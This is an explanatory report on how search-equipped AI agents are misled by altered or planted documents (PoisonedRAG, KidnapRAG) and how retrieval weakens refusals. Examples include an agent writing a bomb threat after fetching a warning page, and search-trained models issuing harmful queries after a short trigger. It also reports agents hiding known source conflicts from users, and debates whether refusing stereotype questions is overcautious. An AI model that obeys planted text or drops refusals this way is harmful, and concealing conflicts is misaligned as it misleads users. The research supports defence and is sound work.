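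Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The agents could search the web as often as they liked, but software rewrote the results to consistently support one plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The agents gave the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases.

That figure includes questions the models could not answer on their own, where they had little to rely on except the search results. When a model had answered a question correctly without search in at least two of three attempts, the altered results still overrode the correct answer 56.4% of the time. The rate was 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in its family, and 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reasoning before answering lowered the rate from 75.2% to 38.5%.

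Larger and newer models are better at resisting an unreliable page, but it still often misleads them. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time and abandoned a correct one in 33 to 40% of cases.

The agents' behaviour is partly defensible because their search results all agreed, whereas the SafeSearch tests placed one bad page among several good ones. If every source names a different chancellor from the one a model remembers, there may well have been an election. But this defence doesn't apply to facts that never change, and for those the altered results still overrode correct answers more than half the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched their answer to a monkey called Albert II after searching.

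The agents were still more likely to adopt a false answer if it was plausible. They adopted an invented name from the altered results in 36.9% of cases, but an answer of the wrong type, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in only 12.6%. A single document can also displace a correct answer, as the outdated texts did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

The 2025 evidence is less direct. Search changed only 4.6% of Qwen3-8B's health answers, probably because ordinary search results usually agree with what a model has learned. The 2026 results suggest that when a retrieved text explicitly contradicts what a model has learned, small models follow the text more than half the time, and the best models do so in a substantial minority of cases.

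The opposite error occurs when the search fails. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on reports about recent developments in AI and found that when the tools returned nothing current, the models used outdated knowledge without saying so. A user who sees that an agent has searched may reasonably assume that its answer comes from the search results.

### Tests with invented facts

If an agent ignores a false page about Laika, it may have judged the page unreliable, or it may have remembered the right answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ruled out memory by using invented facts. One of their questions is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. No such symposium exists, so no model can have memorised the answer, and the agent must rely on the documents.

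The researchers built 1,000 small collections, each with 19 to 29 documents of one or two sentences, and tested ten models on them. One tool, a keyword search, returns the titles and nine-word snippets of up to three documents, and a second tool opens a document in full. The researchers wrote every document and know which answer each one supports, so they can check separately whether the search returned the evidence for the right answer, whether the agent opened it, and whether the agent then answered correctly.

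#### The order of the results

In one experiment, the first page of results always contained one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one on something else. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents and changed nothing else. Putting the wrong-answer document first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers to tell. The effect was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is not confined to weak models.

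The researchers then took away the tools and gave the models all five relevant documents in full. They found no effect of order in nine models and an effect of 7.5 points in the tenth. This suggests the models can weigh conflicting documents reasonably evenly when they have all of them, and that order starts to matter when they must search, choose what to open and decide when to stop. The comparison can't show which of these causes the effect, because the no-tool version also replaced snippets with full texts and removed the limit of three tool calls.

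The experiment is also hard on the agents because the first page showed one document for each answer, although the right answer was the one with more support overall, three documents to two. An agent that stopped there had no good reason to prefer either answer, so the best response was to search again or admit the conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs, which helps explain why it had the smallest order effect.

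#### Answering from the snippet

When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was wrong in all 24 runs in which it did not open the right document and in 12% of the rest. The nine-word snippets often included part of the name the question asked for, so an agent could answer from the snippet without opening anything.

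GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. The agents chose which documents to open, so these figures don't prove that making Opus open more documents would have corrected its errors.

A misleading snippet does much less harm when the agent also receives the page's full text. When Chen and colleagues paired a false snippet with a neutral page, their agents, which usually received the page's text too, repeated the false recommendation in only 1.2% of cases. The travel assistant lacks that protection because it cannot open documents.

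#### A wrong guess from the user

The misleading information can also come from the user. Xiao and Yu added a sentence to some questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six models. It did not fall detectably in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. The models that lost accuracy did so at different stages:

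| Model | Loss of accuracy | Runs in which search returned evidence against the guess | Runs in which the agent opened it | Wrong guess adopted after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% |

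(The arrows run from questions without a guess to questions with a wrong one.)

GPT-5.6 Luna put the guessed name into 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. Qwen3-Next usually received the contrary evidence but often did not open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened most of it and still agreed with the user, which may reflect deference to the user as much as a failure to weigh evidence.

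*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found a similar split with two other models. A wrong hint raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Of the ten misled Qwen3.5 runs, eight had retrieved the correct page but only three had opened it. None of the 21 misled Nemotron runs had retrieved it.

An agent's own earlier searches can have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu started some runs with a record of ten searches along a false trail. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of these runs, compared with 87% when the record was equally long but irrelevant, and 100% with no record. The effect was much smaller for most of the other models.

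#### Stated confidence

It would help if agents were less confident when a page had misled them. Xiao and Yu told their agents to end each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 but analysed only the answers, so their study does not show whether this happens. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had models rate the credibility of answers to questions about technology products on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers containing the false recommendation averaged 0.61 when rated by the model that wrote them and 0.30 when rated by a separate model that did not know about the manipulation. Asking an agent to check its own work is therefore a weak safeguard against a page that has already misled it.

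### Recognising a bad page and discounting it

Models sometimes follow a page that they can recognise as unreliable. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini only to pick out unreliable results, it caught 44.2% of the added pages. As an agent with fixed search, however, it followed the page in 90.5% of runs. If both figures hold for the same pages, the model could identify the page as unreliable when asked, but still followed it when answering a question, in at least 90.5 + 44.2 − 100 = 34.7% of cases. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap".

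The gap may exist even within a single run. Another model read 842 summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning and found that 645 described the added page as unreliable. The attack still succeeded in 19% of those runs, compared with 14% of the others. However, runs failed less often when the summary discussed the credibility of the sources (15%, compared with 35% for the rest). The study also reports 151 failures in the 178 runs whose summaries did not reflect the search results, which can't be right because its other counts give only 150 failures in all 842 runs. Two cells of the table were probably swapped, which would make the correct figure 27 of 178.

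Yang and colleagues saw the same thing in runs that ended with a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of its available reasoning summaries, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all models in this experiment and a second one with a faulty calculator, 4.2% of such answers included a warning. Excluding Meta's Muse Glimmer, which warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

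The simplest remedy is a warning in the agent's instructions, but it has little effect. Dong and colleagues found a reminder about unreliable websites largely ineffective. Yang and colleagues tried three more specific instructions on six models. Without them, the models adopted the altered answer 75.4% of the time. Telling the models to compare the results with their own knowledge lowered this to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with unaltered results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicts with further searches lowered the adoption rate to 70.0% without reducing accuracy, and telling them to report conflicts lowered it to 72.0%. The instructions might help more when only one page is bad, because these agents had no good source to use instead.

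Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the search results were genuine, offers some support for that. They used a longer prompt, based on published security guidance, that told agents to examine and compare sources. With this prompt, the overall attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

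An instruction that helps one model may harm another. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, GPT-5.6 Sol regained 40 points of the accuracy it had lost when the user offered a wrong guess. But MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened more of the contrary evidence.

Labels on the sources have little effect. Yang and colleagues marked the altered results as having low or high reliability and told the models to take this into account. The models adopted the wrong answer in 70.3% of cases with the "low" label and 74.9% with the "high" one. Naming the source made even less difference. The models were misled 72.4% of the time when the results were attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% when they were attributed to the social network X.

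Removing an unreliable page before the agent reads it works better. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter pages for two agents. The filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, and the attack success rate fell by roughly half, about as much as one would expect. Most of the pages it caught were fairly obvious because nobody had tried to disguise them, so a careful forger would get more through. MIRAGE likewise uses software to discount pages, based on a table of trusted types of site, instead of leaving this to the model.

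Operators of a closed index can also delete a bad document as soon as someone finds it. The travel company, for example, can permanently remove its 2023 policy. The developer of an agent that searches the open web can only filter the search results, and has to do so for every query.

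## Retrieved pages that weaken refusals

The bad pages in Dong and colleagues' tests misled people who had asked harmless questions. A retrieval-only agent can also fail when its documents are genuine but the user has bad intentions. A model may refuse to help with fraud or a bomb threat when working alone, but look the subject up and answer when it has a retriever.

Developers teach refusal late in training by showing the model suitable replies to harmful requests and by rewarding the replies that people prefer. This produces a tendency to refuse whose strength depends on the context. Researchers agree that retrieval can weaken this tendency but disagree about why.

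### Five small models with and without a retriever

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B, Mistral0.3-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ("3B" means 3 billion parameters). They gave each model the same requests alone, as an agent that could look things up in Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the web and open pages. They built the web agent twice, with different scaffolds.

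They also tested versions of the four open models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. The developers did this without retraining, by finding and removing a pattern in each model's internal numbers that accompanies refusals. These versions show roughly how a model behaves when its refusal training no longer works.

The requests came from four sets: 538 questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries; 424 prompts about discrimination; 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud; and 250 harmful tasks for web agents, including harassment and cybercrime. A small model trained to grade answers classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its classifications agreed well with human ones on a sample of 50.

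These are some of the refusal rates:

| Model and requests | Model alone | Refusals removed | With Wikipedia | With Wikipedia and safety prompts | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, stereotype questions | 96% | 75% | 52% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma3-4B, harmful web tasks | 88% | 24% | 63% | 79% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmful web tasks | 90% | 10% | 62% | 68% | 67% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmful web tasks | 82% | 58% | 65% | 75% | 62% |
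| Mistral0.3-7B, harmful web tasks | 86% | 46% | 57% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini, harmful web tasks | 75% | Not available | 68% | 70% | 57% |

Many of these figures have a margin of error of 6 to 12 points, so a single small difference means little. But the agent without safety prompts refused less often than the model alone in all 60 comparisons, which covered five models, four sets of requests and three agents.

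Yu and colleagues also claim that agents often behave less safely than the altered models used without retrieval. For refusals in the main experiment, this holds only on the two sets about bias, where the agents refused less than the altered model in 14 of 24 comparisons, and never on the two sets of harmful requests. The altered models are also an inconsistent baseline, since the altered Mistral still refused 93% of the stereotype questions.

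It is debatable whether a model should refuse the stereotype questions at all. One is whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, which has a well-documented answer. An agent that looks up and reports the statistics lowers the refusal rate without doing anything obviously wrong. The results for harmful requests are better evidence of a safety problem, though a reply that isn't a refusal may be fairly harmless there too. On the 200 unsafe prompts, Wikipedia access lowered LLaMA's refusal rate from 98% to 86%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5.

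The safety prompts told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before writing a query and to check its answer for flaws afterwards. They usually restored some of the lost refusals. With them, LLaMA using Wikipedia refused 97% of the unsafe prompts, almost as many as the model alone. But GPT-4o-mini using Wikipedia refused even fewer with the safety prompts than without them, 76% compared with 85%. An operator therefore can't assume that such a prompt will help a particular model.

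Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. In a separate test with Wikipedia, the refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 82% to 24% for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, and from 91% to 70% for one with 27 billion. Without the retriever, the larger model refused only slightly more often, so testing the models that way would have missed most of the difference between them.

Dense retrieval, which many companies use for their own documents, weakened LLaMA's refusals less than Wikipedia or web search did on the two sets about bias, but more on the two sets of harmful requests. It lowered LLaMA's refusal rate from 82% to 36% on the harmful web tasks and from 97% to 68% on the unsafe prompts. Both rates are lower than the altered LLaMA model's (54% and 78%), so with dense retrieval the comparison with altered models holds for harmful requests.

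### One document is enough

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the amount or the quality of the retrieved text weakened refusals. They ran three versions of the Wikipedia agent on LLaMA3.2-3B. The first sent one query and read one document. The second could search four times and receive ten documents per search. The third had the same limits, but software had optimised how it wrote its queries.

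Reading a single document lowered refusals considerably on all four sets of requests, and reading many more lowered them only slightly further. Better queries raised recall, the share of the needed documents that appear among the first five results, from 16.8% to 49.7%, but the agent still refused less often than the model alone. Its safety scores were often slightly better than with the worse queries.

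The recall figures come from HoVer, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The improved agent was better at finding evidence for these claims, but the figures don't measure how relevant its documents were when someone asked for help with a crime, which matters for explaining the result.

Retrieval had no detectable effect on safety when requests were harmless. On 250 such requests, LLaMA's average safety score was 4.39 out of 5 without web search and 4.45 with it, a difference well within chance. Retrieval doesn't seem to make a model produce harmful text that the user didn't ask for, although harmless requests also give it few opportunities to do so.

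Yu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat its task as summarising information rather than deciding whether to answer. Or the scaffold's instructions, which emphasise searching and answering, may outweigh the model's safety training. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because every agent received both the retrieved text and the instructions. Testing an agent with the same instructions and a search tool that always returned nothing would have shown the effect of the instructions alone.

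### The same page delivered in different ways

When an agent runs its own searches, the request affects the query, which affects the pages retrieved and therefore the answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) simplified this in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by choosing the page themselves. Their method, AgentREVEAL, uses 320 harmful requests from a public test set called HarmBench and 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. The user's message contains the page's address, and the agent's only tool returns a stored copy of that page. The setup is therefore closer to an assistant opening a pasted link than to one running a search.

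The researchers tested eight open models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters under four conditions. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Pasted in | The request and the text of the page in one message | 2.47 |
| Fetched in the same turn | The request and the page's address; the model fetches the page and then answers | 2.66 |
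| Fetched a turn earlier | A harmless request to fetch the page, and the harmful request only in the next message | 2.44 |

The share of replies that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% without retrieval to 47.1% when the model fetched the page in the same turn.

More than three quarters of the increase (0.67 of 0.86 points) occurred when the page was pasted in, with no tool involved. The remaining 0.19 points came from having the model fetch the page. Formatting the pasted text to look like a tool's output did not fully close this gap, so the text's appearance does not fully explain it.

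Timing seems to be a better explanation. When the model fetched the page a turn earlier, before seeing the harmful request, harmfulness was 0.22 points lower than when it fetched the page and answered in one turn. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has fetched a page for it.

A follow-up test on six models examined whether separating the fetch from the answer helps only because a second message gives the model another chance to refuse. Fetching the page a turn earlier lowered harmfulness by 0.29 points. Adding a harmless exchange before a single request for both the fetch and the answer lowered it by only 0.10, so an extra turn explains about a third of the benefit.

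An application that opens pasted links could apply this finding by loading the page before the model sees the question. The separation didn't make the models less useful, and their average accuracy on ordinary trivia questions rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. An agent that searches can't easily do the same because it needs the user's request to write its query.

### Pages that warn against the act

The pages also differed in their stance towards the request, and Nawal and colleagues sorted them into five levels. A page at level 1 opposes the act or warns against it, and one at level 2 discusses it without giving what the user wants. Levels 3 and 4 provide part or most of what the user wants, and level 5 provides it directly. When the agent fetched the page in the same turn, the averages were:

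| Page | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Level 1, opposes the act | 2.25 |
| Level 2, discusses without providing | 2.73 |
| Level 3, provides part | 2.71 |
| Level 4, provides most | 2.71 |
| Level 5, provides directly | 2.91 |

The study sums up these results in a formula for the increase over the model alone:

ΔH = α + βB + γ(s − 1)/4

Here α is the increase from any relevant page, B is 1 if the model fetches and answers in the same turn and 0 otherwise, and s is the stance level. Comparing fetching in the same turn with fetching a turn earlier gives β = 0.22, and comparing stance levels 5 and 1 gives γ = 0.66. A warning page fetched in the same turn raised harmfulness by 0.45, so subtracting β leaves about 0.23 for α.

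The formula is approximate. For a level 3 page, it predicts 1.80 + 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.33 = 2.58, but the measured value is 2.71. Most of the effect of stance occurs between levels 1 and 2, and a page that merely discusses the subject is almost as bad as one that provides most of what the user wants. Stance may not be the only cause, because different levels necessarily use different pages, which also vary in length and authority.

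Surprisingly, retrieved pages that argued against a harmful act still raised the harmfulness of the models' responses by 25% on average. The effect was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, though Gemma-3-12B's average was slightly lower with a warning page than without one. In one case, a model with 14 billion parameters refused to write a bomb threat when asked directly, but wrote it after retrieving a fire warden's page about evacuating a building.

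Since the fire warden's page contains no advice on writing threats, the model must have supplied the text itself. Nawal and colleagues think a page on the subject activates related knowledge the model already has, even if the page opposes the act. They examined cases where a warning page had made two Qwen models' answers worse. The pages averaged about 2 on the harmfulness scale, and the answers averaged more than 4. Around 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not occur in the pages.

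They then measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with words typical of a refusal:

| Page in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Warning page | 18% | 30% |
| Same page with the harmful subject's terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

The third version kept the warnings and the sentence structure, so the words about the subject seem to matter more than the attitude towards it. The test probably exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers chose requests for which the warning page had already made a difference, and almost any other page will look safer in such a selection. The number of requests is also puzzling, because the paper describes 50 such requests per model but counts only 26 and 28 in the pool they were drawn from. Still, the off-topic results show the same direction of effect for all eight models.

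#### Much smaller effects on most closed models

Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on six commercial models or model families. The first column below gives the increase with a warning page compared with no page. The second gives the increase from fetching in the same turn rather than a turn earlier.

| Model | Warning page | Fetching in the same turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight open models | +0.45 | +0.22 |
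| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (versions 3.5 and 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

(The two columns for Claude come from different versions, and the figure for the open models in the second column covers pages of every stance.)

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly everything, with or without a warning page. The Gemini models reacted about as strongly as the open ones. With DeepSeek-V3, early fetching made the answers more harmful, so the delay isn't a safe default for every model. All six families have newer versions, which these figures don't cover.

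The first column also leaves out requests for copyrighted text, on which warning pages made Claude, DeepSeek and both Gemini models much safer, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. The researchers excluded these requests because the pages were about copyright enforcement rather than the requested work, making them a poor test of relevance. But they make up a quarter of the 320 requests, and the average for the open models includes them. Including them here would probably turn the increase into a decrease for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The finding that warnings can backfire is therefore well supported for small open models but much less so for commercial ones.

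### Any page, or only a relevant one

Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieved text weakens refusals whatever it contains. Nawal and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a page on a different subject from the request. Average harmfulness was 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 for the model alone.

When someone asks the travel assistant for help with a bomb threat, its index will return hotel limits and meeting notes. If any retrieved text is enough to weaken a refusal, the assistant is at risk every time it searches. If the text has to be relevant to the request, the assistant's narrow index protects it from most harmful requests, and the agents to worry about are those that search the web or a library on dangerous subjects.

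The models behind the average of 1.72 responded differently. With an off-topic page, harmfulness rose by 0.22 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-14B, but fell by 0.66 for Gemma-3-12B. The off-topic pages also dealt with other harmful subjects, such as malware for cash machines. A later test on six models used a Wikipedia article about bicycles, and the average was about 1.74. But in that test the model fetched the article a turn earlier, and the request no longer told it to base its answer on the page.

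The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the quality of the queries, but never forced their agents to read an irrelevant page. An agent that searches for a harmful subject will usually find something about it, so their finding that one document is enough is consistent with only relevant documents having an effect.

The studies also measured different things. Suppose a user asks for instructions based on a page about bicycles, and the model replies that the page doesn't cover the subject. Yu and colleagues might not count that as a refusal, while Nawal and colleagues would give it a low harmfulness score. An irrelevant page could therefore lower the refusal rate without making the answers more dangerous. An unrelated page slightly lowered the probabilities in the refusal test for both Qwen models, which is weak evidence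 for this.

The agent frameworks also differed. Yu and colleagues used existing ones, whose instructions may encourage the model to answer. Nawal and colleagues wrote their own and gave the model the same basic safety instructions with and without the page. Part of the effect that Yu and colleagues attribute to retrieved text may therefore come from the framework.

Rerunning Yu and colleagues' agents on the same requests, while changing only what the search tool returns, could settle most of this. The tool would return nothing, a random harmless page, or the real results, and researchers would record both refusals and the harmfulness of the answers. Qwen2.5-3B would be a good first model because both teams used it. If refusals fell even when the tool returned nothing, the scaffold would be responsible. If they fell as far with a random page as with the real results, Yu and colleagues would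 be right that the presence of text lowers refusals, whatever the text says. On the present evidence, the relevance of the retrieved pages explains most of the harmful answers, and the presence of a retriever may have a smaller effect on whether the model formally refuses.

### Models trained to search

The models in these experiments had learned to refuse and were then given a tool. Developers increasingly also train small models to search, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a high reward. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, asked what this does to refusals. (This is a different team from the one that tested agents with altered search results.)

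The researchers started from three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. All four had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The researchers then trained them to answer factual questions with a search tool, using one of two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO or GRPO. A correct answer in the right format received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer received at most 0.3. None of the training questions was about refusing, and no part of the reward depended on safety.

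The training did not lower refusal scores on harmful requests when the models had a local copy of Wikipedia to search. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.5 out of 100 after training, compared with 91.8 before, and Llama scored 97.1, compared with 96.2. When the trained Qwen model did search, it often turned the request into a harmless query. For example, when asked how to launder money, it looked up the legal consequences of money laundering.

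The other models' queries were less reassuring. The researchers also scored each query for safety, where 100 means that it would not lead to harmful information. The trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its queries. It was refusing requests while searching for the information it had refused to provide. Anyone who checked only its refusals would have thought the model was safe.

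#### Searching before deciding whether to refuse

The trained models' refusals became much weaker when a short trigger led them to search before deciding whether to refuse. An ordinary user could use some versions of this trigger. In the worst case for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average safety score of its queries fell 68.6%, from 72.3 to 22.7. For Llama, the largest drop was 69.6%. The models also tended to keep searching with more specific harmful queries until they found an answer.

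The same Qwen model's answers also became less safe, with their safety score falling from 91.0 to 62.1 in the worst case with web search. Leading the model to start its reply agreeably, without a search, lowered the safety score of its queries much less, to between 60 and 66, so an agreeable opening does not explain the full effect of the early search. Even when the reply contained a brief refusal before the first search, the queries that followed were often harmful.

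The study presents the 68.6% drop as a comparison with the original models, but the numbers come from the trained model with and without the trigger. The original Qwen model also scored only about 36 or 37 when led to search first. On those figures, the trigger accounts for most of the 50-point fall, and training for search adds at most about 14 points. The comparison is rough because the study doesn't give the original model's score for each version of the trigger. The trained models still did worse in both model families, and GRPO did more damage than PPO, so reinforcement learning worsened a weakness that instruction tuning had left in place.

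This fits with the commitment bias that Nawal and colleagues describe. The models in their experiment had no special training for search, and they also became more compliant after fetching a page for a harmful request. In both studies, the model is safest if it considers the request before using the tool.

#### Two kinds of training that pull apart

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to a conflict between two stages of training. Instruction tuning teaches a model to refuse a harmful request or turn it into something harmless. Reinforcement learning for search rewards correct answers, and queries that closely follow the question are usually best at finding them. A model that learns to repeat the user's question in its queries will also do so when the question is harmful.

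With the trigger, the trained models' queries more closely resembled the harmful request. The cosine similarity between the query and request embeddings rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while the safety of the triggered queries fell.

The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal states that distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones. For Qwen, they recorded the model's internal state at the start of a query, with and without the trigger, and took the difference between the averages. Shifting the original model's internal state along this direction changed the safety of its queries, which suggests that the direction helps determine what the model searches for. By step 200, the trained models' internal states lay about two and a half times as far towards the harmful end as the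 original models' did.

#### A penalty during training

The remedy uses the same direction. Each time the model starts a query in training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text so far, and the software measures how far its internal state points towards the harmful end. Write h for that state and d for the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d),

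where r_task is the ordinary reward for a correct answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Queries on the harmless side of the line lose nothing.

The training data contained only ordinary factual questions, but between 10% and 14% of the queries still fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average h · d of about 0.04. With λ = 16, a query with that value loses 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 from a maximum reward of 1. The model therefore learns to avoid the harmful side.

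After 200 steps of training with the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for query safety under the trigger, compared with 37.0 for the original model, and Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell. A penalty based on a random direction did not help, so the improvement depends on using the right direction.

The penalty reversed the damage from training for search, but it left the models no safer than they were before that training. At a score of 39.7 out of 100, many of the queries are still harmful. The researchers tested the penalty only against the trigger they had used to find the problem, and someone who knew about the penalty might find another trigger. Developers who train a small search agent should use a similar penalty, but they will still need other protection.

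### Checking the request before the first search

Limiting the agent to one read-only tool, as least privilege recommends, does not prevent this failure, because the harm is in the answer. Changing how the agent reads a page doesn't help much either. Nawal and colleagues found that average harmfulness across six models was 0.92 points higher with full pages than without retrieval, 0.88 points higher with only the five most relevant extracts, and 0.58 points higher with summaries. On-topic text seems to cause the increase, and any summary or extract that is useful to an honest user stays on topic.

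Filtering by content works better, depending on which text the filter checks. The researchers tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 577 pairs of harmful requests and pages. It flagged 97.1% of the requests alone, 45.6% of the pages alone, and 86.1% of the pairs when given both together. It flagged none of 488 harmless requests. For a retrieval-only agent, checking the user's request before the first search is therefore simpler and more effective than checking every page.

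The check is also well timed, because the model has not yet acted on the request. It matters more for some models than for others. When the models could choose whether to retrieve anything for a harmful request, o4-mini retrieved in 1.4% of cases and Qwen2.5-3B in 85.1%.

The 97.1% figure applies to requests that state their purpose openly. When the researchers replaced these with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, the filter flagged none of the instructions when it checked them alone, and 35.0% of the instruction-page pairs when it checked both together. A user who hides the purpose of a request will therefore often get past the filter.

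In the main experiment, filtering the finished answer reduced the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% when the agent fetched the page in the same turn. The study reports a false-positive rate of 21 to 25% for the filter, but doesn't specify whether this is the share of blocked answers that were safe or the share of safe answers that were blocked.

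## False documents planted for the agent to find

Checking a request before the first search can stop some harmful questions, but it doesn't protect an honest user whose question leads the agent to a false document that an attacker planted. The attacker has to get the document into the search results and then get the agent to treat its contents as true. Dong and colleagues' tests skipped the first step.

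### Retrieved, then believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted document. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the document for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the document. These conditions correspond to the two probabilities in the earlier formula for an attack's success.

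The researchers took 100 questions from each of three datasets, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. The system they attacked was simpler than an agent because it retrieved five texts once and then answered. With Google's PaLM 2, it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions (real search queries), 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO (built from Bing searches).

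Neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, texts that met only the retrieval condition filled all five places in the results but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts written only to be convincing filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the convincing texts filled nearly all the places, presumably because a false statement about a subject is already relevant to questions about it.

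Zou and colleagues then attacked an agent that used the same loop as Yao and colleagues' agent and had only two actions, search and finish. The attack's success rates fell to 72%, 58% and 52%. The agent writes its own queries, so a document written to match the user's question probably matches those queries less well. Later searches can also retrieve genuine pages that contradict the planted document.

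### Why more searches can help or hurt

Suppose an employee of the travel company plants a page saying that the hotel limit in Lisbon is €400. The retriever returns it in 60% of searches, and the model believes it half the time it sees it. With one search, the share of wrong answers is

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

Now let the assistant search three times, with independent results. The chance that it sees the page at least once is

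1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

If the agent doesn't cross-check and still believes the planted page half the time, it answers wrongly in 0.936 × 0.5 = 47% of runs. The extra searches make it less reliable because each one is another chance to find the planted page.

Extra searches also bring in genuine pages, which may make the assistant doubt the false one. They do better than a single search only if this cross-checking cuts the share of runs in which the assistant believes the false page, among those in which it sees it, from 50% to below 0.30 / 0.936 = 32%. Forced extra searches helped Dong and colleagues' agent, but conditions were more favourable there because the bad page could appear only once and exposure could not grow.

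Several planted pages can reverse the benefit of a second search. The search may return another page with the same €400 limit, which looks like confirmation. If this raises the assistant's belief in that limit to 75%, the assistant is wrong in 70% of runs.

Real searches are rarely independent. Three nearly identical queries will return much the same pages, so exposure may stay close to 60%. An attacker can also make the searches depend on one another by using one document to influence what the agent looks for next.

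### Documents aimed at successive steps

In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses a series of planted documents. The first answers a query the agent is likely to write and steers it towards a different search. Further documents keep the agent searching in that direction, and the last supplies the attacker's answer. Only planted documents in the corpus cover the new subject, so the later ones don't compete with genuine documents for retrieval.

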